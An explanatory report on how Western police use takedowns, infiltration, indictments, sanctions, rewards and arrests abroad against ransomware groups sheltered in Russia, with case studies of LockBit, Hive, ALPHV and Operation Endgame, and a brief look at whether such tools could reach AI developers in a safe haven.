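# Takedowns, Indictments, Rewards and Travel Arrests Against Criminals in Safe Havens, and Whether They Would Work Against AI Developers

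## Why police cannot arrest some criminals where they live

Police cannot arrest someone in another country on their own authority. They need that country's police to make the arrest and its government to hand the suspect over. A haven is a country that will neither extradite a suspect nor seriously prosecute them. Russia has become one for ransomware groups, whose software locks a victim's files so that the group can demand payment. The United States, Britain, Germany and their partners have responded with remote enforcement, which is action officials take against people or property linked to a haven without entering it. They seize servers and money outside the haven, expose members of the groups, publish charges, offer rewards and wait to arrest suspects when they travel.

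In December 2019 the United States announced charges against Igor Turashev, a Russian whom it accused of being a system administrator for the hacking group Evil Corp. The FBI alleged that he and the group's leader, Maksim Yakubets, had stolen or extorted more than $100 million in hacks that affected 40 countries. The BBC's *Evil Corp* describes how reporters went to Russia about two years later to look for the two men. Russian authorities were not looking for Turashev, and public records showed three companies in his name, all with offices in the Federation Tower, a skyscraper in Moscow's financial district. A receptionist found a mobile number for the firm, but the person who answered hung up on hearing that the callers were journalists. The reporters never met Turashev, but the company records and offices suggest that he lived openly, since people in hiding do not usually rent space in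 a landmark under their own names.

More recent cases are similar. In July 2026 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of three Russians over Media Land, a company that allegedly rented servers to hackers who did $62 million in damage. According to Lyngaas (2026), in *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*, the business ran from a corporate office in St. Petersburg and had been listed in Russian company records since 2015. A senior FBI official told Lyngaas that Media Land's people were "likely still shielding criminal activity".

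### What the law allows

The strongest obstacle is constitutional. Article 61 in the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *Constitution of the Russian Federation*, an English text that includes amendments up to 2014, forbids deporting Russian citizens or extraditing them to another state. Ordinary law also bars extradition. CJAD's *Extradition*, a page of Russian law in a University of Nottingham database, reproduces Article 464 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which makes requests for Russian citizens inadmissible. A Russian prosecutor therefore could not lawfully send Turashev to an American court.

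Foreigners who live in Russia have less protection than Russian citizens. The Prosecutor General may extradite them under a treaty or, where none exists, if the other state gives an assurance that it would do the same in a similar case. He may still refuse if the suspect committed the act on Russian territory, as a hacker who attacks an Ohio hospital from a flat in Moscow arguably has.

A ban on extraditing citizens does not by itself make a country a safe haven. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the ban in Article 61 of Russia's constitution, a British minister replied in a written answer that it was not unusual and that many EU partners had similar constitutional provisions (Hansard, 1995). A state that refuses to extradite its citizens can still prosecute them itself, and under Russian law a Russian prosecution for the same act is one of the grounds for refusing a foreign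 request. In ransomware cases, however, Russia rarely prosecutes.

The United States also has no extradition treaty with Russia. Lyngaas (2024), in *Russian man accused of being connected to multimillion-dollar ransomware gang is extradited*, gives this as the reason the FBI typically has to wait until suspects leave the country. Signing a treaty would probably help only a little. Article 15 of Russia's constitution ranks treaties above ordinary statutes but below the constitution itself, so on a plain reading a treaty would not override the constitution's ban on extraditing citizens and would mainly help with extraditing foreigners.

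The United States and Russia do have a 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance, which entered into force in 2002. According to *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty with the Russian Federation* (Elsea, 2018), a briefing for the US Congress, each country agrees to help the other's investigators take testimony, obtain documents, locate people, carry out searches and freeze assets. The treaty has no procedure for handing over an unwilling suspect to stand trial. People can travel to the other country to take part in a criminal proceeding, but only if they agree to go. Nobody may arrest them during the visit or for at least seven days after their part ends. A prisoner who agrees to go must return afterwards.

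Either government may also refuse a request that would prejudice its "security or other essential interests". Both governments regard that phrase as broad enough to cover anything they might call a political offence. Before refusing, a government must consult the other to see whether it could help under some conditions.

Asking a safe haven for help can also alert the suspect. Meduza (2017), a Russian news outlet, recounts a meeting in Moscow in May 2009 at which FBI agents gave Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) evidence that the hacker nCux was Roman Seleznev of Vladivostok. A month later, nCux announced that he was closing his business, and his profiles vanished from several forums. According to the case file, FSB agents had warned him. Seleznev also told an accomplice by email that an FSB unit protected him. That claim alone is weak evidence, since he may have been boasting, but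 it fits the timing. Cases like this give foreign police good reason to withhold evidence from a haven's authorities.

None of these legal limits would matter much if Russian police went after the same people under Russian law. By most accounts they leave hackers alone as long as the victims are not in Russia or its former Soviet neighbours. Some of the American evidence against Evil Corp dated from around 2010, when Russian police still worked with their US colleagues, as the BBC reporters note. By the time of the reporters' visit, Moscow routinely brushed American accusations aside. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study of Russian cybercrime by the security company Recorded Future, treats the lack of punishment as, in many cases, a sign that the Kremlin tolerates or approves of the conduct. One cybercriminal told an interviewer that his biggest concern was that the FSB and Western police might work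 together. *Organised Cybercrime*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, cites the remark and adds that such cooperation looked unlikely.

### How a ransomware group works

Most large ransomware groups run as a kind of franchise, called ransomware-as-a-service. A core group, the operator, writes the software, rents it out with technical support, and can leave the break-ins to other criminals, called affiliates. The affiliates share the ransom with the operator and do not need the skill to build ransomware themselves. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) compares three of the most prominent groups, Conti, LockBit and BlackCat, using more than 500 sources, including the groups' own messages. All three had Russian origins and used this model.

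The American case against Dmitry Khoroshev shows what an operator does. In May 2024 the U.S. Justice Department unsealed 26 counts against Khoroshev, of Voronezh, Russia, as the alleged creator, developer and administrator of LockBit. According to SecurityWeek's *LockBit Ransomware Mastermind Unmasked, Charged*, prosecutors say he helped design the software, recruited affiliates, and maintained the servers and the leak site, where a group lists its victims and publishes their stolen data.

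An attack usually begins with access to a company's network. The affiliate may break in himself or buy access from an "initial access broker", who steals passwords or finds weaknesses and sells them. He copies sensitive files and then runs the ransomware, sometimes on thousands of the victim's computers. The victim faces two demands, to pay for the key that unlocks the files and to pay for a promise not to publish the copies. German police say two related groups, GandCrab and REvil, pioneered this double extortion, while RUSI traces the theft of data to a different group, Maze, in 2019. A victim with good backups can ignore the demand for a key, but backups don't prevent publication, so the leak site is as important to the business as the software.

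Victims pay in cryptocurrency, which made ransomware viable as a large business because it let criminals collect money with some anonymity. Affiliates of Qilin, currently the most active group, keep at least 80 percent of each ransom, according to *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (Krebs, 2026). Affiliates of Phobos, another ransomware operation, allegedly paid for access to the software, and prosecutors say a Russian named Evgenii Ptitsyn oversaw the wallet that collected their payments. Laundering services then hide where the money came from.

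Other contractors serve the groups. *The Ransomware Hunting Team*, a book quoted by the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2026), describes "cryptor" providers, which disguise ransomware from antivirus scanners, and Bitcoin "tumblers" that give discounts to gangs that use them regularly. Conti at one point had 65 to 100 salaried staff, a personnel department and employment policies.

Ransomware operators and their affiliates cannot sue each other. An affiliate has to trust someone he knows only by a nickname to pay him, supply decryption keys that work and keep his identity from the police. Operators go to some expense to earn that trust. When REvil launched, its front man deposited $1 million in the escrow account of a Russian crime forum to show that he was serious. Phipps and Nurse found that all three groups they studied emphasized brand-building.

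### Which parts lie inside the haven

Most of the ransomware operators live in safe havens. According to the charges against him, Khoroshev lives in Voronezh, Russia. In April 2026 German police named Daniil Shchukin as the head of GandCrab and REvil and said that he presumably lived in Russia, probably in his home city of Krasnodar. The journalist Brian Krebs infers from old online accounts that the administrator of Qilin is in St. Petersburg, but no court has tested this.

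Affiliates are more scattered. Qilin works with English speakers, which is unusual for a group based in Russia. The BBC reported arrests of alleged hackers in South Korea, Kuwait, Romania and Ukraine during one international operation in 2021. Almost all the victims are abroad, which is partly why the authorities in the haven tolerate the attacks.

Criminals in safe havens may use servers in countries where police can reach them. Media Land sold "bulletproof hosting", server space from a provider that knowingly serves criminals and helps them evade the police. Its headquarters were in St. Petersburg, but it also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, according to the Justice Department's account in Townhall's *Russian Nationals Charged in Sprawling Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* (2026). Dutch or Finnish police can enter a data centre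 in their own country with a warrant.

Criminals' money also crosses borders, and other governments can then try to seize it. In February 2023 the Justice Department asked a court for cryptocurrency accounts that it linked to REvil, including a wallet tied to Shchukin that held more than $317,000. Other criminal proceeds are turned into cash in Russia. Bloomberg, using research by the analysis firm Chainalysis, reported that many firms that exchanged criminals' cryptocurrency for cash were in the Federation Tower, where Turashev's companies had their offices.

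The people who could rebuild a criminal group are mostly in places where foreign police cannot go, but those police can reach much of what they need to make money. Remote enforcement targets these resources in the hope of affecting the people.

### The tools

Each tool acts on something different.

- A takedown, the seizure or disabling of the servers and domains that a group depends on, acts on property, and so does the seizure of cryptocurrency.
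- Infiltration acts on trust, because affiliates who learn that police have been reading an operator's records have reason to stop working with him.
- A public indictment, a set of formal criminal charges that a court has released, acts on reputation by attaching a real name and often a photograph to a nickname.
- Sanctions act on property and business ties: they freeze a person's assets in the sanctioning countries and bar firms there from dealing with him.
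- A reward offer buys information from people close to the suspect.
- An arrest abroad acts on the suspect's body, and needs him to leave the haven.

Governments combine these measures. An American grand jury indicted the Media Land defendants in December 2024, and the court kept the charges secret. Sanctions followed in November 2025. In July 2026 the court made the indictment public, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the defendants' links to foreign governments.

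The order in which police use these tools matters, because a suspect who has seen his own face on a wanted poster will be more careful about travelling than one who does not know about the charges. The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026) describes the arrest of Vladimir K., a 28-year-old Russian whom German police suspect of having been a developer for Qilin. Japanese police detained him in May 2026 while he was on holiday in Osaka, and Japan flew him to Germany in October. Despite the risk of making a suspect more careful, German police published the name of Vitaly Kovalev, the man they believe led the Trickbot and Conti groups. BleepingComputer reports that Interpol also issued a red notice for him, which asks police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. The German police presumably decided that exposing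 Kovalev was worth more than a small chance of catching him off guard.

### The question about AI

Suppose a group of countries made it a crime to train AI models above some level of capability, and another country sheltered people who kept doing it. Would the same tools work against them? Training a large model often takes months on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips usually sit close together in one or a few data centres, because they have to exchange results constantly, and a large training run can draw as much electricity as a town. It also takes researchers and engineers who can set up the run and fix it when something breaks, and a great deal of money for chips, power and salaries. A ransomware group can rent small numbers of servers from a hosting company and move when it has to, but a developer cannot easily move a building full of chips. That building may stand entirely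 inside the haven, while the chips, the money and some of the staff may come from outside it. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can fit on a few ordinary disks, anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file, and running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did. If police shut down the data centre a week after the run ended, they would stop the next model, but copies of the last one might already be in several other countries.

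## Seizing servers, domains and cryptocurrency abroad

A single takedown can reach servers, domains and money in several countries. In March 2026 the US Justice Department led an operation against SocksEscort, a service that infected home and small-business routers and let criminals route traffic through them to hide their locations. According to Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* (2026), the authorities seized 34 domains and 23 servers in seven countries, froze about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency and disconnected the infected routers. A month earlier the service was offering customers about 8,000 infected routers.

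### How a takedown works

Investigators have to find the servers that matter, which criminals usually hide behind other machines. Many sites that sell attacks on other websites use Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits between a website and its visitors and conceals where the site is hosted. Cloudflare has the real address and can give it to police. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2018 arrest that began with a suspect's Cloudflare account, which was linked to his Google account. Payments can also reveal where a server is. Dutch police had been monitoring Hansa, an illegal online market, on a server in the Netherlands. When the market moved to a server in Lithuania, a payment from a Bitcoin address in the old server's logs led police to it.

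Police need legal authority in each country where a server is located. Within the EU, a prosecutor can send a European Investigation Order, which asks another member state to carry out a search or gather evidence. Requests to countries outside the EU usually go through mutual legal assistance. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, helped prepare both kinds of request for the first phase of Operation Endgame, a campaign against the malware that ransomware groups use to get into networks. Eurojust also held five coordination meetings, as it reported in *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024).

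Until 2016, American judges could issue search warrants only for devices in their own districts, with few exceptions. That year, a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allowed a single warrant to cover any number of devices if criminals have hidden the devices' location, or if the victims are spread over five or more districts. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how the FBI has used the change against botnets, which are networks of infected computers.

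Companies can also get their own court orders. In June 2026 Microsoft used RICO, an American law against organised crime, to target two malware programs, Amadey and StealC. The programs had different developers but shared infrastructure, so Microsoft's lawyers treated them as one conspiracy, according to ITPro's *This operation marked a shift in strategy* (2026).

Authorities try to act everywhere at once, because an operator who loses one server may copy or wipe the others. In May 2024 Eurojust ran a coordination centre so that police in seven countries could act simultaneously. Speed also helps preserve evidence, since the operators of seized attack-for-hire sites that Vu and colleagues studied often erased their logs before reopening.

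Police seize domains differently from servers. A domain name is an entry in a directory that tells computers which server to contact. A company called a registrar sells the name, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. Either can point the name at a police server, so that visitors see a notice instead of the site. Infected computers that contact the name for instructions also reach the police server. This technique, called sinkholing, cuts the criminals off from those computers and gives police a list of the machines that need cleaning.

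Police sometimes clean infected computers themselves. When several countries took over the Emotet botnet in 2021, they replaced the malware on victims' computers with a file that blocked contact with its operators. In 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and sent the infected machines an uninstaller. When police recover stolen passwords, they usually pass them to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether criminals have their login details.

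### What police can seize, and from whom

Servers are the simplest target when they are in a country that cooperates. One physical machine can run many virtual servers, each rented to a different customer, so a small raid can have a wide effect. In October 2026 Dutch police took dozens of machines belonging to Virtualine, a bulletproof host, from a data centre in Limburg. Hundreds of virtual servers went offline, and police obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Such records can lead to arrests. After the first phase of Endgame, police used a seized customer database to trace people who had bought access to infected computers through a botnet called Smokeloader, and detained five.

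Control over domains depends on where the registrar and registry are. In the attack-for-hire seizures of December 2022, 43 of the 49 domains had American registrars, and Namecheap alone had registered 40. The FBI could therefore take almost all of them with the help of a few firms. It left one site to local police because both its hosting and its domains were outside the United States. In a second round of seizures in May 2023, 9 of the 13 domains had American registrars, and Namecheap had registered 7. Some operators had probably learned which registrars to avoid, though the second group is small.

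Because cryptocurrency has no registry that a court can order to change an entry, what police can do depends on who holds the private key, the secret number that authorises a payment. If a suspect keeps his coins at an exchange, the exchange holds the key, and a court with power over the exchange can order it to freeze the account and hand over the coins. If he keeps the key himself, police have to find it, perhaps on a seized computer, or get him to disclose it. They then have to move the coins to their own wallet before an accomplice with a copy of the key moves them elsewhere.

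Published figures do not always distinguish money that police hold from money they have only traced. Eurojust reported in 2024 that a main suspect in the police campaign Operation Endgame had earned at least €69 million by renting out infrastructure for ransomware. Investigators were watching his transactions and had permission to seize the coins, but had not yet done so. In June 2026 the campaign's website announced in a subheading that police had seized over €41 million in cryptocurrency, but the text of *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* describes the coins as "identified, flagged, and thereby restricted from use". Flagged coins are harder to spend, but the police do not necessarily have them.

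### Hosts that ignore the police

A takedown is much harder when the hosting company is on the criminals' side. In March 2026 Virtualine began selling an "additional protection plan", promising that if police sent an official request about a customer's server, it would move the server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on. According to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider* (2026), within hours of losing its main domain in October, the company posted an open letter on a second domain, claiming that a rebrand might take a day or less. Silent Push, a security company that had tracked Virtualine's network since February, found parts of the network still reachable but poorly connected to the rest of the internet.

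Foreign police cannot seize servers inside a haven without the haven's help. Foreign governments can sanction the companies that run them, but sanctions do not shut down servers in Russia. TechRadar's *Another bulletproof hosting service has been locked down by global law forces* (2025) reports that Britain and Australia joined the United States in sanctioning the host Media Land. The sanctions came with measures against a front company for Aeza, another host, which had tried to escape earlier sanctions by rebranding.

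Hosts that serve Russian hackers may still depend on equipment and connections abroad. In May 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Stark Industries, a hosting company with Moldovan owners. The owners had about 12 days' warning from media reports on leaked documents that named them. They transferred the network to a new Dutch company, and a single Dutch internet provider connected it to the outside world. Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, a year later, Dutch financial investigators raided two data centres and three business addresses, seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men, whom they accuse of breaking EU sanctions law. The sanctions had failed to shut the network down, but they gave the Dutch authorities a crime to investigate once it moved to the Netherlands.

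### Operation Endgame

Endgame is the longest test of repeated takedowns. Police and prosecutors from Europe and North America, later joined by Australia, have announced five main phases since May 2024. Most targets are programs that either break into a computer and install other malware or steal passwords that ransomware affiliates can buy. The organisers hope that disrupting the supply of these programs will hurt many ransomware groups at once.

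| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Cryptocurrency | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | over 100 | over 2,000 | €69m traced to one suspect, not seized | Eurojust |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, Trickbot, WarmCookie | over 300 | 650 | €3.5m seized | Eurojust |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | over 1,025 | 20 | $140,424 seized, according to one trade magazine | Europol, trade press |
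| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | over €41m flagged | Endgame website |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | no figure announced | Endgame website |

The counts come from the authorities, who mix servers they seized with servers they only disrupted. The money figures are also incomplete, since police seized some of the money between the main phases. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports a total of €21.2 million by May 2025, of which only €3.5 million came from that month's action. The figure for November 2025 comes from CPO Magazine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* (2025) reports that the same phase included 11 searches and the arrest in Greece of VenomRAT's suspected main operator.

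Several of the targeted malware programs came back. Police hit Bumblebee and Trickbot in May 2024 and had to target them again a year later, along with Qakbot, which had begun to reappear within months of the FBI's 2023 operation. DanaBot resurfaced after the May 2025 phase, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* (2025). Some of the 2024 suspects had earlier helped to run Emotet, so the same people may be behind a new program. IcedID and Pikabot do not appear in the later lists, but the people who ran them may not have stopped.

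In June 2026 Microsoft and the police disrupted more than 200 servers that controlled the infostealers StealC and Amadey, and cut criminals off from over 18,000 infected computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026). StealC's operators adapted by moving part of their infrastructure to Virtualine's network, which police hit in late October, as Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* (2026) reports. In November police took down another 102 StealC servers. The authorities announced no arrests in that phase, so the operators were presumably free to rebuild again.

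The operations did help victims. In June 2026, police and their partners cleaned 14,971 hacked websites that had been spreading SocGholish, a program linked to Evil Corp. In November they recovered about 6.4 million stolen logins, according to Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* (2026). People who change a stolen password make it worthless to whoever bought it, even if the seller has resumed operating. Alon Gal, who runs the security company Hudson Rock, doubts that the operations trouble the criminals much. He told heise online in *Operation Endgame 3* (2025) that they tolerate risk well and that publicity from police operations does not discourage them.

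### How long attacks fell after one series of seizures

Server counts do not measure whether crime fell. Vu and colleagues had better data on a smaller kind of crime, distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called "booters" sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disrupt online games or school exams. The researchers worked with the police, monitored the booters each week and ranked them by size before the seizures. The FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and Dutch police took down 49 domains belonging to 48 booters on 14 December 2022, and 13 domains belonging to 11 booters on 5 May 2023. Nine booters lost domains both times.

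Police redirected the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted, which let the researchers count visitors. They used a commercial web-analytics service to estimate traffic to other booters. To measure attacks, they combined records from two sets of decoy computers, which log attempts to misuse them, with alerts from the security company Netscout and the totals that 207 booters published on their own sites. They also read forum posts and more than 34,000 chat messages. They fitted a statistical model to two years of weekly attack counts, allowing for trends and seasons, to estimate how far attacks fell below the expected level.

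The researchers report that attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent worldwide after the first wave, but the individual sources vary more. The model's coefficients correspond to drops of about 39 and 43 percent in the two decoy datasets, which record only attacks that are amplified by bouncing traffic off badly configured computers, a method booters commonly use. The corresponding drops were 16 percent in Netscout's data on the same type of attack and 13 percent in the booters' own totals. Netscout's data showed no significant fall in the other main type of attack. The estimates are also uncertain. For one decoy dataset, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3 percent to one of about 62 percent.

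The first wave of seizures reduced attacks for about six weeks at most. The researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound on the effect because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets also show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any dataset.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Operators generally kept almost the same domain name but changed the ending, and some had bought spare domains in advance. Because the other 23 booters from the first wave never reopened, the second wave mostly hit operators who had already shown they would rebuild, which may explain why it achieved so little.

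Customers were slower to return. The seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before December 2022, while the domains that replaced them settled at about 5,000. About a quarter of the IP addresses that reached a seized site visited at least one other seized site, so some customers already knew of alternatives. The NCA had also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. They drew about 7,000 visits over two months, but most of the traffic stopped after about a week.

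It is less clear who supplied the attacks once volumes recovered. After a similar operation in 2018, the biggest surviving booter had absorbed the seized sites' customers. This time, two booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, but they did not absorb the customers of the seized sites. Small new booters appeared instead, and some customers may have changed their methods. Users of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, seemed more afraid of arrest than five years earlier, and fewer thought booters were legal.

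A ransomware group may be harder to rebuild than a booter because its affiliates must trust it with large sums, but its operators have far more money to spend on new servers and more reason to continue. The six-week figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for ransomware.

### ALPHV

The ransomware group ALPHV, also called BlackCat, had taken nearly $300 million from victims by late 2023. That December the FBI, with European and Australian police, seized its darknet websites. The FBI also gave more than 500 victims a tool to unlock their files, which spared them nearly $70 million in ransom demands, according to the Carnegie paper.

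The group was soon back online. Darknet sites run on the anonymising network Tor, which has no registrar that can redirect an address. Anyone who holds a site's private key can control its address, so criminals who keep their key can still use it after police obtain a copy. ALPHV still had its key and briefly regained its old site before moving to a new one. Police who obtain the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the funds out of the criminals' reach, which they cannot do with a Tor address.

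Two months after the seizure, ALPHV's ransomware crippled Change Healthcare, an American company that processes payments for health providers, and left some pharmacies unable to process payments for prescriptions. The company may have paid a $22 million ransom. An affiliate who claimed to have carried out the attack then complained that ALPHV's operators had kept all the money, and the group shut down. It had survived the loss of its servers, but could hardly keep recruiting affiliates after apparently robbing one. Police had probably weakened the group, but its own operators did the final damage. The later operation against LockBit directly targeted affiliates' trust in the group's operators.

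### Should police hack servers abroad?

Police often hack criminals' systems to carry out a takedown, sometimes without knowing which country those systems are in. Britain and France passed laws in 2016 that allow police to hack computers in serious cases, and Germany, the Netherlands and Australia have since widened their police powers. The practice is controversial even among countries that work together.

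The Carnegie paper supports takedowns, with reservations. It argues that downtime spares people who would otherwise have become victims, even if the group later recovers. European police who took down Emotet expected it to return within months, and they counted it as a success when it took almost a year. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who points out that nobody concludes from occasional bank robberies that laws against theft are useless. That comparison is only partly convincing, because police can usually arrest a bank robber they have identified, while an operator in Russia can keep trying.

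Supporters also argue that the alternative to police operations may be military ones. In 2020 US Cyber Command reportedly disrupted Trickbot, the botnet that Endgame was still targeting in 2025. Military operations are secret, and a foreign government may see them as hostile. The police generally need a judge's approval and must account for their methods if a case reaches court. Gavin Wilde and Emma Landi make a similar argument in RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive* (2024), and add that joint operations build trust between police forces.

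The most serious objection is that entering a server remotely can violate another country's sovereignty. Police who do not know where a server is cannot ask the host country for permission first. A friendly government may forgive the mistake, but Wilde and Landi accept that a hostile one might not distinguish a police operation from a military attack. They and the Carnegie paper call for common rules among governments, but rules agreed among friendly states would not bind Russia. Police also have a weaker excuse when they know that a server is in Moscow, because they would be choosing to enter Russian territory remotely without consent.

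Other critics worry that police who remove malware may alter thousands of victims' computers without telling them first. The Justice Department has said in several cases that its software collected no personal data, and in a 2021 operation the FBI had an outside expert check its method beforehand. But such checks are not always compulsory, and it is unclear who would pay if police software damaged an innocent company's systems. Governments that buy or develop hacking tools may also support the market in software flaws that criminals use.

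The American legal basis is less secure than the British one. In 2015 the FBI took over a child abuse website and used malware to identify more than 1,300 of its users, but some defendants successfully argued that the warrant was invalid outside the issuing judge's district. The 2016 change to Rule 41 dealt with that problem, but it was a change to court procedure, and Congress did not pass a new law on police hacking. Some scholars therefore expect further challenges. Wilde and Landi consider these objections valid but call for clearer legislation and more resources, because they think a military response would be worse.

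Sceptics also say that criminals keep rebuilding what police take down. The Carnegie paper concedes that there is no standard way to measure success. It recommends more frequent takedowns, with companies watching for rebuilt servers, to make each recovery slower and more expensive. The booter study offers only limited support for that advice. The second wave of takedowns came less than five months after the first, and every operator who came back after the first wave also came back after the second.

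## Infiltrating a group and exposing its members: the LockBit operation

A ransomware operator who loses his servers can usually rent others within days. His affiliates' trust is harder to replace, and police can damage it by getting inside his systems and publicly proving they did. In February 2024, Britain's NCA and its partners tried this in Operation Cronos against LockBit, then the largest ransomware group.

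LockBit's affiliates typically kept 80 percent of each ransom, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. They built copies of the ransomware and bargained with victims through a control panel, a private website that the operator ran. The operator's records therefore showed which affiliate had attacked which victim, and anyone who broke into the operator's systems could find this out.

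Victims have to trust the group too. A company with good backups would be paying only for a promise to delete the stolen files, and it cannot check whether the group does so. The group therefore needs a reputation for deleting files once it is paid. If police can show that it keeps them, the next victim has less reason to pay.

### The precedent: Hive

The FBI had already used secret access to help victims. In late July 2022 its agents got into the network of Hive, a ransomware group that had attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (2023). The agents stayed for six months, copied decryption keys and passed them to victims. Nextgov's *Justice 'Hacked the Hackers' of Hive Ransomware, Stopping $130M in Demands* (2023) reports that the FBI gave more than 300 keys to victims under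 attack at the time and more than 1,000 to earlier victims.

*Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive* gives three examples of ransoms the keys saved victims from paying: $5 million for a Texas school district, $3 million for a Louisiana hospital and $10 million for a food services company. The agents presumably kept quiet because Hive could have changed its keys as soon as it learned of the intrusion. In January 2023 they seized two servers in Los Angeles that held the group's most important records and took over its darknet sites.

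The Justice Department put the total saving at about $130 million. That is the amount Hive had demanded, so the real saving was probably smaller, since some victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower ransom. Even so, by staying silent for six months, investigators helped victims in a way that a quick seizure could not have.

### Getting into LockBit

LockBit was a much bigger target. According to Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025), the security company Secureworks found that LockBit accounted for 25 percent of all victims listed on ransomware leak sites in 2023, compared with 12 percent for its closest rival, ALPHV. American prosecutors say the group attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and took at least $500 million in ransoms.

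French authorities brought the case to Eurojust in April 2022. Before the police acted, Eurojust held five coordination meetings and Europol, the EU's police agency, held 27 operational meetings (Eurojust, 2024). Paul Foster, who heads the NCA's cyber crime unit, told Computer Weekly that his officers could have focused entirely on finding LockBit's leader, taking down its websites or arresting people around the world. Instead, they did some of each in a planned order and told the public what they had done.

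Officers first infiltrated LockBit's network and copied its data, including the source code of its platform and records on 194 affiliates. The National Crime Agency's announcement, *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*, did not reveal when or how they got in. LockBit's leader, who used the name LockBitSupp, blamed a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Other criminals pointed out that the flaw had been public for more than six months, which made him look careless with their secrets.

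According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*, LockBit's darknet sites began returning error messages on the evening of 19 February 2024 and came back an hour later with a notice that the NCA controlled them. Trend Micro, a security company, had some stake in the operation's success because it had helped the police by analysing an unreleased version of the ransomware.

Police took 34 servers in the Netherlands, Germany, Finland, France, Switzerland, Australia, the United States and Britain, according to Eurojust. None was in Russia, so the police did not need Russian help to take them. The NCA counted 28 servers that belonged to affiliates, which may be among the 34. The authorities also seized the servers behind StealBit, a tool that affiliates used to copy victims' files, and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. At the same time, police arrested two suspects, in Poland and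 Ukraine, and American prosecutors unsealed charges against two Russians, Artur Sungatov and Ivan Kondratyev, whom they accuse of attacking companies with LockBit.

They also obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys, and had over 2,500 by May. Unlike the keys from Hive, most of these probably reached victims only after the operation became public, too late to help those who had already paid or rebuilt their systems.

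### Turning the leak site on the group

On 20 February the NCA reopened LockBit's leak site, keeping the group's design. The site had listed victims beside timers counting down to the publication of their data. The NCA used the timers to count down to police press releases, criminal charges and technical reports. Officers posted new material daily and, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*, shut the site down at the end of the week.

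Affiliates who logged in to the control panel found a personal message telling them that police had taken it over and might be in touch. The NCA also published the list of affiliate accounts and screenshots from inside the panel. Most account names were ordinary first names that affiliates probably did not use elsewhere, so outsiders learned little about who they were. But an affiliate could recognise his own account and know that police had read his conversations with victims.

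Trend Micro noticed that 20 of the accounts were created in December 2023, the month police seized ALPHV's sites. LockBitSupp had been trying to recruit ALPHV's affiliates, so some of the newcomers had probably left ALPHV for LockBit, which was also compromised.

The seized servers also held files stolen from victims who had paid. Prosecutors allege that LockBitSupp kept copies after he and his affiliates had promised to delete them. The NCA later said that the group did not routinely delete data after payment, and that some paying victims received decryption software that did not work. This is probably the most useful evidence the police published for future victims of LockBit, and perhaps of other groups, because victims cannot verify that their stolen data has been deleted.

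The police promised to reveal who LockBitSupp was when the last countdown ended. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, and he now doubled the offer. When the timer ran out, the police did not name him and only hinted that he had been talking to law enforcement. Many forum users found this an anticlimax and some thought the police had been bluffing, but less than an hour later people on Telegram were calling him a snitch.

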